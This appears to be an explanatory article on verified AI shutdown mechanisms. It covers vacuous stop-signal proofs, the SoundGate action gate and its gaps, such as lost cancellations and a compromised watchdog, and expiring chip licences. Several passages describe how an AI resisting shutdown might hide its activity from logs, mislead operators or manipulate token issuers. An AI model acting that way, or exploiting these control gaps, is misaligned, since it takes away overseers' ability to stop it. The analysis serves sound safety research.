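# What verified AI shutdown mechanisms assume about the stop signal

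## What a shutdown proof assumes about its signal

A shutdown mechanism is the part of an AI system, or of the software and hardware around it, that stops the system on command. It may be a program that cuts an AI agent off from its tools, or a circuit in the chip the agent runs on. Developers mostly rely on tests to show that such a mechanism works. Some researchers want stronger evidence and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a design meets an exact description of what it should do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The assumptions matter a lot for an off switch because the proof begins when a stop signal arrives. Whether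 a signal arrives depends on people, monitoring software and networks, and the proof usually covers none of these.

Suppose engineers have proved that a system halts within a time δ (delta, say half a second) of receiving a stop signal. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, the property reads:

□ ( received ⇒ ◇≤δ halted )

The box □ means "always", so whatever follows it holds at every moment of a run, which is one complete history of the system. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then". The diamond ◇ means "eventually", and the subscript ≤δ adds a deadline, so ◇≤δ means "at some moment between now and δ from now". "Received" is true when the mechanism takes in a stop signal, and "halted" is true once the system has stopped.

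The word "halted" needs its own definition. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may have handed work to another agent or scheduled a task for later, and this work can continue after the agent has stopped. Stopping the agent could even start a new task, if a program is set to run one when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. If "halted" means only that the agent's own process has ended, the proof may be correct while the agent's work continues elsewhere.

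An if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. In a run in which no stop signal ever arrives, "received" is never true, so the property holds at every moment, even if the system spends a year copying customer records to a stranger's server. Verification specialists call this vacuous truth, or antecedent failure when the "if" part never becomes true. A standard example, used in *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, is the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request, which may hold because nobody made a request. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a mechanical check that forms a second formula, in this case □ ¬received ("a signal never arrives"), and flags every run that satisfies it.

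Vacuous results are not rare. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had language models translate descriptions of real software systems, each paired with one property to prove, into a form that a proof checker accepts. Their pipeline judged 13,608 of these pairs provable, but 1,235 of those were trivial or vacuous. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the automatic checks in their own catalogue of AI agent programs. They found 47 that could pass because the thing to check was missing, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, missed one because it skipped cases from law reports outside its reference list.

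Those were defects, and someone could repair them. With a shutdown property, vacuous runs are normal and mostly welcome, since most runs of most systems need no stop. The difficulty is that a missed stop, a run in which the system became dangerous and no signal arrived, satisfies the formula just as a harmless run does. The formula has no term for danger, so it cannot separate the two. The property that people presumably want from an off switch is a different one:

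□ ( danger ⇒ ◇≤T halted )

where T is short enough to prevent the harm. To get from the proved property to this one, somebody must also establish that danger leads to a signal. There is a gap in the other direction too. A forged signal makes "received" true, and the system then halts exactly as the engineers proved. That is a false stop, one that no authorised party wanted, and it counts as a success under the formula.

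### Safety, liveness and the deadline

Computer scientists sort properties of this kind into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. As examples for an AI agent, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives never holding two conflicting commitments at once (safety) and eventually responding to every high-priority request (liveness). *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits the exact definitions to Alpern and Schneider. Under those definitions, a finite part of a run can refute a safety property for good, but never a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

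The formula includes δ because, without it, the property would require only that a halt eventually follow every signal, and a system that had ignored the signal for ten years would not yet have violated it. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as implying an unstated bound, and a guarantee without a bound on the wait is often unacceptable. A deadline lets an observer with a stopwatch detect a violation. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) found that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety, although a response without one is a textbook case of liveness.

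Some verified mechanisms avoid the question of response time by proving a pure safety property. The stop contract in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the paper behind a verified gate called SoundGate, has four clauses of this kind. One is that a run has no further effects after the caller has observed the stop. Such a clause is attractive to prove because it concerns only what the gate lets through. It also requires nothing of the operator, the person or organisation with the authority and means to send the signal.

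The proof also needs an assumption closer to liveness, that the operator will eventually send a signal when there is danger. Without a deadline, no record of past behaviour could refute this assumption, because the operator might still press the button later. Adding a deadline makes it testable, but also makes it a claim about human reaction times, which no one can derive from the mechanism's code.

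### What the component assumes about its environment

Engineers usually verify one component of an installation at a time and write down what it needs from everything around it, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. The result is a contract (A, G), where A lists the assumptions about the environment and G lists the component's guarantees. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation satisfies A ⇒ G, and a valid environment satisfies A. The component therefore has to meet its guarantees only if the assumptions about its environment hold.

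For the halting mechanism, A might include that the processor executes instructions as documented, that the clock runs at the right speed and that nobody has overwritten the mechanism's memory. G is the shutdown property. Written out in full, the engineers have proved

A ⇒ □ ( received ⇒ ◇≤δ halted )

which has an "if" inside an "if". When A fails, the guarantee lapses. When A holds but no signal comes, the guarantee stands and does no work. A reader who checks only the first condition, and finds a sound processor and an accurate clock, may easily overlook the second.

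Contracts can be chained. If the supplier of a message service guarantees delivery within two seconds while the network is up, that guarantee can discharge the shutdown proof's assumption about delivery, leaving the assumption that the network is up. Traced back from the mechanism, the chain runs through the network and the console to the human operator, whose actions no supplier guarantees and no proof covers.

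Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe that verification before deployment does not in general rule out errors at run time, because nobody can show that assumptions about an environment hold until that environment is fixed. They propose monitoring the environment after deployment and raising an alarm when it breaks an assumption. This would help with parts of a shutdown system. Software can check every few seconds that the link to the console is working, but it cannot check in the same way that the person at the console would recognise a danger and act on it. A stop mechanism's environment is also unusual because it contains the AI that the mechanism is meant to stop, which may be able to act on the network, the monitoring software or the staff.

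Two recent proofs about AI systems state such assumptions explicitly. *AI Harness* (2026) starts from a set of states that a controlled system provably never leaves, provided that assumptions about sensors, authorisation and outside disturbances hold. It then defines the event that one of these assumptions fails at a given step, which includes cases where an intervention "is not authorized or executable". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of shutting down and putting the shutdown button outside an inner sandbox. Any AI able to break out would then press the button, which would warn its developers. The paper's informal theorem concludes that developers will never create an AI with a certain dangerous set of capabilities. One of its four assumptions is that the developers stop building stronger systems after the warning, and the paper notes that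 they might continue.

### Operators in the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the best-known general scheme for such guarantees. It proposes that developers of safety-critical AI supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. (As a footnote explains, "safety" here has its everyday meaning, which is wider than the technical sense above.) In the formal version, the world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Assumptions about operators and channels belong in the world model. If it includes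 a network that never drops a message, the verifier will not test that assumption.

The paper lists remote kill switches among the "low-hanging fruit", tasks that need no complex specification or world modelling and could bring benefits soon. This is fair for the switch itself, because its specification can start at the point where it receives the signal. A claim about dangerous events does need world modelling, because whether an event leads to a signal depends on people.

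An accurate and readable model of human behaviour is probably out of reach, so one proposal is for the world model to treat a person as nondeterministic. It gives a class of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them. If the class includes an operator who never sends the stop signal, nobody can prove that danger leads to a halt by way of the operator. The proof may go through if the class leaves such an operator out, but then whoever wrote the model has assumed that the operator is vigilant. Some theorems on corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to accept correction and shutdown, state this assumption as a formal condition.

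Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that no world model will be accurate enough. They reply that every approach to safe AI depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. That seems right, and it is an advantage over just claiming that a system "has a verified off switch". But stated assumptions can still be false, and small errors accumulate. By the paper's simple bound, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were one in a thousand, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound over a thousand steps would be about 37%.

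They also recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and disabling it when such signs appear, with a backup ready to take over where an abrupt stop would be dangerous, as in a moving car. This is sensible advice, but it adds another sender of stop signals, which must also detect the problem in time.

### Four links and a time limit

Everything between a dangerous event and the mechanism's receipt of the signal makes up the stop-signal channel. It has four links.

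The first link is detection. A person or a monitor has to notice the danger. A monitor is software that watches the system, and it may itself be an AI. Next, someone has to decide to stop the system, which may involve waking a manager or accepting the loss of a day's work. In some designs the monitor decides. Both links depend on operator availability, the assumption that someone able to send the signal is watching, recognises the danger and acts in time. Song and colleagues list thinking speed, attention to detail and reliability among the traits of human operators that limit which systems people could control at all.

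The third link is sending and delivery, and the fourth is acceptance by the mechanism. For these links, a proof assumes channel integrity, meaning that a genuine signal arrives unaltered and in time, and that the mechanism does not accept a forged one. Acceptance is harder when the stop request reaches a language model as text, because the model may take it for an order from an authorised operator or for a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider has planted to manipulate the model. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes this problem in explaining why it adds signatures to shutdown requests. A proof covers the signature check if "received" means that raw data has reached the machine, but it assumes the check works if "received" means that the signal has already passed it.

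Each link takes time. Write d₁ to d₄ for the delays of the four links and H for the time from the start of the danger to the harm. The stop comes soon enough only if

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + δ < H

*Bounded Response*, a catalogue entry for the pattern, includes the theorem that justifies adding the delays. If B follows A within one time limit and C follows B within another, then C follows A within the sum of the two limits. The theorem requires a maximum delay for every step, rather than an average. An operator who usually answers in two minutes but sometimes takes two hours has a limit of at least two hours.

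Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes four minutes, the decision takes twenty, delivery and acceptance together take three seconds, and δ is half a second. A harm that unfolds in fifteen minutes will be over before the decision is made, and cutting δ to five milliseconds would not change that. H is also probably the quantity people know least about, and for some harms it is close to zero. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that shutdown cannot necessarily undo the effects once an agent has sent information outside its containment or altered another organisation's system.

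### An invented example with numbers

The links can fail outright as well as run late. The table below uses invented figures to trace 100,000 dangerous cases through the chain. In each row, "success" means success in time, and the third row covers sending, delivery and acceptance together.

| Step | Success rate, given the step before | Cases lost here | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
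| Decision to stop | 0.95 | 4,500 | 85,500 |
| Delivery | 0.99 | 855 | 84,645 |
| Halt | fails once in a billion | fewer than 0.0001 | 84,645 |

The system stops in about 85% of dangerous cases, although the mechanism is close to perfect. Replacing the mechanism with a crude switch that fails once in a thousand times would leave the system running in about 85 more of the 100,000 cases. Raising detection from 0.90 to 0.95 would let it stop in roughly 4,700 more. On these figures, a better proof would be a poor use of money, though a developer whose current switch failed one time in five would conclude otherwise.

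The multiplication uses the chain rule of probability:

P(stop | danger) = P(detect | danger) × P(decide | detect) × P(deliver | decide) × P(halt | deliver)

The bar means "given", and each factor is also conditional on the danger and on all the earlier steps, so the rule does not require the steps to be independent. For example, staff might hesitate on the alarms they notice late at night. The 0.95 already includes that effect if it was measured on dangers that staff had detected. A rate from a daytime exercise in which everybody expected the alarm would be a different quantity and would not belong in the product.

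Independence does matter once a designer adds a second monitor. If each monitor misses 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangers get past both. If they miss the same cases, 10% still do. Dalrymple and colleagues state the independence condition when they describe this kind of calculation for redundant components. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own design, in which the worker cannot alter what belongs to a separate checker. They have not shown that the errors of the two are uncorrelated, which they think matters more as AI models come to write both.

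Estimating the rates is a harder problem. Organisations can count how often staff notice ordinary faults and how long they take to respond, but those figures may not hold for an AI that tries to avoid being stopped. An AI has a reason to do so if it pursues a goal it could not complete after a shutdown. It may be able to interfere with several links at once, for example by keeping its activity out of the logs or giving the operator a plausible account of an alarm. Song and colleagues treat systems that act to prevent humans from shutting them down as a separate challenge for off switches, beyond engineering a reliable mechanism. More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measured failure rate holds only while conditions resemble those of the measurement. Their examples include human drivers who might grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and an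 AI that recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

Suppose detection succeeds in 90% of ordinary faults but in only half of the cases where the AI conceals what it is doing. If the other figures stay the same, the system stops in about 47% of the concealment cases. The other figures might well fall too, and a log of ordinary faults cannot be used to estimate by how much.

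## SoundGate: a verified stop gate that leaves the operator outside the proof

SoundGate is a small program between an AI agent and the outside world that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, presents the program and proofs about its central logic. The proofs show that the gate enforces decisions, but Khan acknowledges that someone else has to make them.

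### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a software library that calls a language model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Frameworks come with stop controls, such as approval gates, which pause a run until a person allows or refuses an action, cancellation, which ends a run, and timeouts, which end a run that takes too long. Khan tested these controls in LangGraph (its Python and JavaScript versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None of the six reliably held back actions.

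The worst failure concerned approval. An agent can start several branches of work at once. When one branch reached an approval gate, the framework suspended only that branch. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had this fault. (CrewAI asks for feedback only after the action.) Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval gate ran during the pause, and none of the 694 that came in a later step or depended on the gate did. A faster operator would not have helped, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to anything that could deliver a decision.

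Cancellation failed differently when a tool was running on a separate thread. All five Python frameworks reported the run as cancelled, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened even with ordinary asynchronous code. Timeouts gave mixed results. Both versions of LangGraph could also repeat a finished action when a run resumed after approval.

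When real language models chose the actions, 215 of 1,200 runs carried out an action during the pause. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Khan had picked tasks likely to cause the problem. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Even there, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches with consequential actions contained more than one. Khan calls the gap latent in everyday use, which seems fair, but a model's habit of acting one step at a time is a poor substitute for a working pause.

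Other developers have met similar problems. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that surrounds an agent, describes how a stop races against tools, retries and open approval requests. If an approval request is still on screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" runs the step. One of the stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers found no cause. Ordinary testing can easily miss faults that depend on timing, which is a good reason to want a proof.

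### The admission rule

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make every consequential action in a step wait until all approvals in that step are settled, which gives up the parallelism. It can let some actions through during the pause. Or it can require permission for each action from a component that the step's own schedule does not control. SoundGate takes the third option and places that component in a separate process. Khan acknowledges that a framework could build one in, but an external gate works with several frameworks and does not depend on each maintainer's repairs.

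The developer puts a wrapper, 22 lines long in Python, around each tool that can affect the outside world. The wrapper submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the reply is "release". A submission has three parts: the run it belongs to, a key, and a flag that marks whether the action needs approval. The key is a name for the action, such as "refund" followed by an order number, and it must stay the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate checks each submission in a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

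1. If someone has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this run and key, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
3. If the operator has rejected this action, the gate refuses it.
4. If the flag marks the action as needing approval, the gate records it as pending and holds it.
5. Otherwise the gate releases the action and records the release.

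The gate also receives decision and cancellation messages. A decision names a run and a key and carries a yes or a no. After a yes, the gate first checks whether the run has been cancelled and releases the pending action only if it hasn't. A cancellation marks the whole run as cancelled and drops its pending actions. Both a no and a cancellation are stop signals, but a no applies to a single action, while a cancellation also covers everything the run submits afterwards.

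Khan proves four properties of this logic:

- **Hold-until-decided:** the gate never releases an action that needs approval before it has recorded a decision.
- **Reject-cancels:** it never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- **Dedup-on-replay:** it releases each combination of run and key at most once.
- **Fence-on-cancel:** once it has registered a cancellation, it refuses all later submissions from that run, including those from threads that are still working.

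These are safety properties, so a gate that refused everything would satisfy all four. Khan also checked that legitimate work gets through. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 consequential actions submitted to it, with a median overhead of 1.1 milliseconds each. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action got through during a pause.

The third property is meant to prevent an operator's approval from being used more than once. In *Resume Means Resume*, a follow-up on how frameworks continue interrupted runs, Khan (2026) had several processes resume the same pending approval in LangGraph at the same moment. In most configurations, the approved action ran once for every process, although the design called for one approval to permit one action. A first attempted fix rejected the extra processes only after their actions had run, because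 the check came too late in the framework's sequence. SoundGate's rule would release the first submission and refuse the rest if they all carried the same run and key.

### The proofs and what they cover

Khan used four verification tools and a set of comparison tests. Verus checks proofs about programs written in Rust, the language the gate is written in. TLA+ is a notation for describing a system as a set of states and permitted steps. Its model checker, TLC, visits every reachable state of a small version of the system, while its proof system, TLAPS, can cover versions of any size. Loom runs a short Rust program under every possible interleaving of its threads.

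| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model of the admission logic, one message at a time | 11 items verified, no errors |
| TLC | Every order of messages for up to four runs with three keys each | 74,805,201 distinct states, no violation |
| TLAPS | The same TLA+ model with any number of runs and keys | All 68 proof obligations discharged |
| Loom | The gate's actual Rust code with two competing threads | Three test programs, no failures |
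| Comparison tests | The Rust code against an executable copy of the Verus model | 12 million operations, no difference |

The TLC figure of 74,805,201 can be explained by counting the possible states of each run. In an open run, each action is not yet submitted, held, released or rejected, so three actions give 4³ = 64 combinations. A cancelled run has no held actions, which leaves 3³ = 27. Two more states presumably represent a closed run, with or without an earlier cancellation, whose individual records the gate has deleted. That makes 93 states per run, and 93⁴ is exactly 74,805,201. The count thus covers every combination of the gate's records at that size, but it does not include a clock or any sign of whether the agent is doing something dangerous.

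Randomised tests showed that, in an early version, an agent could get a held action released by resubmitting it with the approval flag switched off. A later approval would then have released it a second time. Checks with TLC and Verus each revealed a second fault, in which a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both. The five steps listed above follow the preprint's algorithm, which does not show the first fix. A working gate also has to keep holding an action that is already pending, whatever flag comes with the new submission.

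Khan also planted five faults in the code to test whether the checks would detect them. An exhaustive comparison of a small version caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which weakened the check for a cancelled run at the point where an approval arrives and matters only when a decision and a cancellation race each other.

This is strong evidence about a small piece of logic, but not an end-to-end proof of the running program. The Verus and TLA+ proofs are about models, and only the comparison tests connect those models to the code. Khan rightly treats these as tests rather than proof. They found no difference in 12 million operations, so the chance of a difference per operation is below about one in four million at 95% confidence, but only for operations drawn the way the tests drew them. The proofs do not cover the Rust compiler and standard library, the network connection, the operating system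 or the disk. They also do not cover an optional version that keeps copies of the gate on three servers. That version reuses the verified core, but Khan has not verified the software that keeps the copies in agreement.

### What the installation has to supply

The largest condition is complete mediation, the requirement that every action with an outside effect pass through the gate. The term comes from older work on reference monitors, programs that check each access to a protected resource. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool's actions bypass the gate, but the four properties still hold because they concern only the gate's replies.

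Khan offers several ways to meet this condition. A code checker can look for unwrapped tools, though it misses tools that the program selects while running. Linux kernel settings can make the gate the only network address the agent's tools can reach, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of an unapproved payment. Files and communication between local programs need separate restrictions. In Khan's test, an unwrapped tool could bypass the gate through the network, files and local communication, and the restrictions blocked all three. Language models may also invent tool names, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs on one service. A framework that passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler would need to wrap that handler too.

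In the follow-up, Khan writes that complete mediation follows from SoundGate's position. The original preprint more cautiously describes it as an assumption. That caution is justified for installations that use only wrappers. With kernel restrictions in place, the later claim is reasonable for the channels they cover.

The installation also depends on a trustworthy wrapper. The wrapper sends the approval flag with each submission, so if it marks a bank transfer as needing no approval, the gate will release the transfer at step 5. An approval also applies only to a run and a key. If the key is "refund" plus an order number, the gate does not check the amount, and the operator must rely on the wrapper to carry out the refund shown on the screen. Khan mentions using a fingerprint of the action's full details as the key instead, which would tie an approval more closely to its content.

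Then there is the operator. Khan leaves the operator's availability to the installation and assumes that nobody has compromised the operator. Decisions carry a tag that the gate verifies before it changes any record:

tag = HMAC-SHA256(secret, run ‖ key ‖ approved)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard keyed checksum, ‖ joins text together, and "approved" is the yes or no decision. An outsider cannot produce a valid tag without the secret, and in Khan's attack test the gate refused both forged approvals and forged rejections. The tag shows that someone who holds the secret made the decision. A thief with the secret can approve anything, and so can an operator who is under threat or looking at a falsified screen. Whoever runs the installation is responsible for keeping the secret safe and replacing it from time to time.

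The formula covers decisions but not cancellations, which name a run but have no key or verdict. Protecting cancellations against forgery would therefore take a separate tag. A forged cancellation would cause a false stop, which is usually the less harmful error, although an attacker who could cancel runs at will might make the agent useless.

Nothing in the proofs requires the operator to decide well, either. Someone who approves every request without reading it satisfies hold-until-decided perfectly.

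### Operator decisions as environment actions

The TLA+ model treats the operator as part of the environment. Such a model has a formula called Next, which lists every step that may come after the current state, and SoundGate's includes this one:

∃ r, k, ap ∈ BOOLEAN : Decide(r, k, ap)

The sign ∃ means "there exists". At any moment, a yes-or-no decision ap may arrive for some run r and some key k. The model doesn't specify the reason for a decision or require that a decision ever arrive. Submissions and cancellations can also come in any order.

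This is the nondeterministic treatment of people that Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme allows, and it works well for safety properties. The four properties hold for every possible sequence of decisions, so they hold whether the operator is careful, careless or absent.

The natural liveness property for this gate is that every held action eventually gets a decision or is cancelled. The property is false in the model's histories where no decision ever comes, so Khan places it outside the gate's scope and makes the operator and the framework responsible for it.

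Proving it would take an extra assumption, such as the weak fairness that Khan's follow-up uses in its liveness check on a reference design. Under weak fairness, a step that remains possible forever must eventually happen. For SoundGate's operator, that would mean a request left open long enough always gets an answer. This assumes the operator is available, but only in a weak sense, because "eventually" sets no deadline. TLC could then confirm the liveness property without any evidence that the operator actually answers.

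### A watchdog for pending decisions

A held action might wait forever, so Khan adds a watchdog, a separate program with a timer. When an action has been pending longer than a set limit, the watchdog sends the gate an ordinary rejection for that run and key. The gate refuses the action from then on, even if a valid approval arrives later. If the operator still wants the action, the agent must submit it again under a new key.

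Khan tested this with a limit of half a second. The watchdog's rejection took effect, and neither a resubmission nor a late approval could reverse it. An action approved in time went ahead despite the watchdog's later rejection. A real installation would use a limit of minutes or hours. The agent loses legitimate work if the limit is too short and the operator is briefly away, while a limit that is too long may leave the run idle. An unapproved action stays blocked in both cases.

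The watchdog requires no new proof. The model already allows any decision at any time, so a property that holds for all histories also holds for those in which the watchdog's timer sends some of the rejections.

If the watchdog crashes or loses its connection, its rejection does not arrive and the action stays held, as it would have without a watchdog. A late or repeated rejection does no harm, because the gate refuses any decision about an action it has already released, and a second rejection changes nothing. These are the failures Khan considers, and the argument is convincing for them.

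A compromised watchdog is more worrying, because an attacker could use it to approve pending actions. The published formula uses the same secret for approvals and rejections, so a watchdog that can sign one can sign the other. This is an inference from the formula. Khan describes sending rejections as the watchdog's only capability, which is true of the program as written. A fairly simple remedy would be to give the watchdog a separate secret that the gate accepts only for rejections.

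### Lost approvals and lost cancellations

The watchdog handles a missing decision about a held action, but a missing cancellation has a different result. This difference is again an inference, based on the admission rule, and Khan does not prove it.

If the network loses an operator's approval, the action stays pending. But if the operator cancels the run and the network loses that message, the gate has no record of the cancellation. Step 1 therefore does not apply when the agent submits an email that needs no approval. Steps 2 to 4 do not apply either, so step 5 releases the email.

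| Message that fails to arrive | Action that needs approval | Action that needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stays held | Goes ahead, as intended |
| Rejection | Stays held, though a later approval could release it | Not applicable |
| Cancellation | Stays held, though a later approval could release it | Goes ahead, although the operator wanted to stop it |

When no signal arrives, the gate holds actions that need approval but lets all others through. Suppose an agent performs 240 actions an hour, 12 of which need approval. If a cancellation fails to reach the gate for fifteen minutes, the gate will hold about 3 actions and release about 57 in that time.

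None of this breaks a proved property. Fence-on-cancel applies to runs that the gate has recorded as cancelled, and here there is no such record, so the property again holds vacuously, this time in a deployed mechanism. Khan argues that network and message-decoding faults are harmless for safety because a lost or garbled request leads to no release. In a test, none of 180,000 malformed inputs produced a release, which supports this. The argument holds for submissions and approvals. A lost cancellation doesn't cause a release by itself either, but it leaves in place the permission that allows the next one.

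The gate's memory shows the same pattern. Khan's gate does not save held actions to disk, because if it loses a hold, it will hold the action again when the agent resubmits it. Losing a cancellation would be dangerous, so the gate has an optional log that writes cancellations to disk before it acknowledges them. After a forced crash and restart with the log on, the gate still refused actions from cancelled runs. With the log off, it would lose its cancellations in a crash.

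Acknowledgements also help with delivery, because an operator who gets no reply to a cancellation can send it again. If that fails too, the operator may be able to shut down the gate itself, since the wrappers refuse every action when they cannot reach it. Khan confirmed this by killing the gate in the middle of a session. Shutting down the gate blocks every run that uses it, but does not depend on a message reaching it. A broken link between agent and gate also blocks all the agent's wrapped actions, but if only the operator is cut off from the gate, only actions waiting for approval are blocked.

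Acknowledgements cannot help when the operator never sends anything. An installation could mark every consequential action as needing approval, so that silence would always block it. But the hypothetical operator above would then get 240 requests an hour and would probably soon be approving them unread. A timer that cancelled the whole run whenever the operator failed to renew it could also handle silence, with less work for the operator. Expiring permissions are based on this idea.

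## Expiring run permissions: stopping an AI by withholding renewal

An expiring permission, or lease, lets a system run for a limited time and lapses unless renewed, so whoever issues it can stop the system by doing nothing. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building this into the chips that run AI. They argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of very capable AI. Much of the paper concerns "provably compliant hardware", devices that provably meet a formal specification, such as a lock that opens if and only if it receives the correct key.

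One application Tegmark and Omohundro list is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. These tokens are short digital messages that only their issuer can produce. If each token expires soon after it is issued, the issuer can shut down every AI system that depends on the tokens by no longer issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape the laboratory. A regulator could also issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its own machines. The two authors cover the idea in a few sentences in an appendix of research problems. They describe what a proof about such a chip should establish, but supply neither the proof nor a design.

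They credit the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. His *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022) describes chips that are idle by default and sketches three ways to authorize their computation. In one, the chip spends digital coins from a wallet that an outside party fills. In another, it exchanges signed messages with a controller that grants a number of computations at a time. The third and simplest uses a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The manufacturer combines a fixed text with each of many secret random numbers, hashes each combination and builds the results into the chip. To unlock some computation, the issuer reveals one of the secret numbers. The chip hashes it with the text, looks for a match among the stored results and then erases that entry so the number can't be reused. The manufacturer cannot add entries later, so the chip has a fixed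 lifetime supply of computation.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a different mechanism, "mortal AI", in which the software has a built-in expiry date and the hardware, which contains a clock, will not run it afterwards. The AI stops without anyone withholding renewal, so a careless issuer cannot keep it running by habit. However, nobody can bring the date forward. If an AI with a 90-day life becomes dangerous on day 10, this mechanism would not stop it for another 80 days.

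### What the proof needs instead of a stop message

The shutdown property in the first section took a received signal as its starting point. A token-fed chip has to satisfy a different property:

□ ( running ⇒ valid )

"Running" is true while the chip computes. "Valid" is true while the chip holds a genuine token that has not expired according to the chip's own clock. The new property requires "valid" to be true whenever "running" is. If no message ever arrives, "valid" is never true and the chip must stay idle, whereas the earlier property held in that case whatever the system did. Cutting the network cable would block a stop message, but it also blocks renewal, so the chip must now stop once its current token expires. The new property is also a pure safety property, since a single moment of computing without a valid token violates it.

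The goal is still for the AI to halt within some time T of danger arising. This is guaranteed if the issuer stops issuing tokens within time d of the danger, no chip then has more than L of permitted running time left, and d + L is less than T. The proof depends on a correct clock, unforgeable tokens, no stockpile of tokens, and an issuer who withholds renewal, but no longer on the delivery of a stop message.

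Ordinary clock drift is a small problem. A clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million, an illustrative figure, adds 0.18 seconds to an hour, though without correction the error would reach about 26 minutes in a year. Tampering is much worse, because someone with access to the chip could stop the clock. The current token would then never expire, and the chip would run indefinitely without violating the formula.

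Digital signatures can make tokens practically unforgeable, as long as nobody steals the issuer's signing key. Requiring signatures from several parties makes such theft harder. Suppose a token needs six signatures from nine regulators. A thief must then steal six keys, but any four regulators can stop the chip by refusing to sign. If a stop message needed six signatures from the same nine, four reluctant regulators could prevent the stop. Requiring several signatures therefore makes missed stops less likely and false stops more likely with expiring permissions, and does the reverse with stop messages.

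An owner can stockpile keys without forging any. Aguirre notes that a chip could request more keys than it needs and save the surplus for later. A fixed expiry time on each key prevents this if the clock is reliable. If a key's time limit starts only when the chip uses it, the owner can store unused keys indefinitely.

The proof doesn't cover the issuer, just as SoundGate's didn't cover the operator. Withholding renewal requires no message, but someone still has to recognise the danger and decide not to renew. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves think AI systems will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and the people who issue tokens would be an obvious target.

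### Offline licensing and flexible guarantees

Most of the detailed work on such permissions is called offline licensing. A licence is a small signed file that the chip can check without a live connection to the issuer. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version for existing chips that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, a change to the code built into a device. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time the chip's work. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names that chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used. It then records the licence as used, counts down the cycles and halts at zero unless it finds another licence. Petrie estimated that this could be ready within a year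 for chips with common security features, but acknowledged that attackers with physical access might defeat it.

A hardware version followed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. The block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. After verifying the signature, the block adds to a usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

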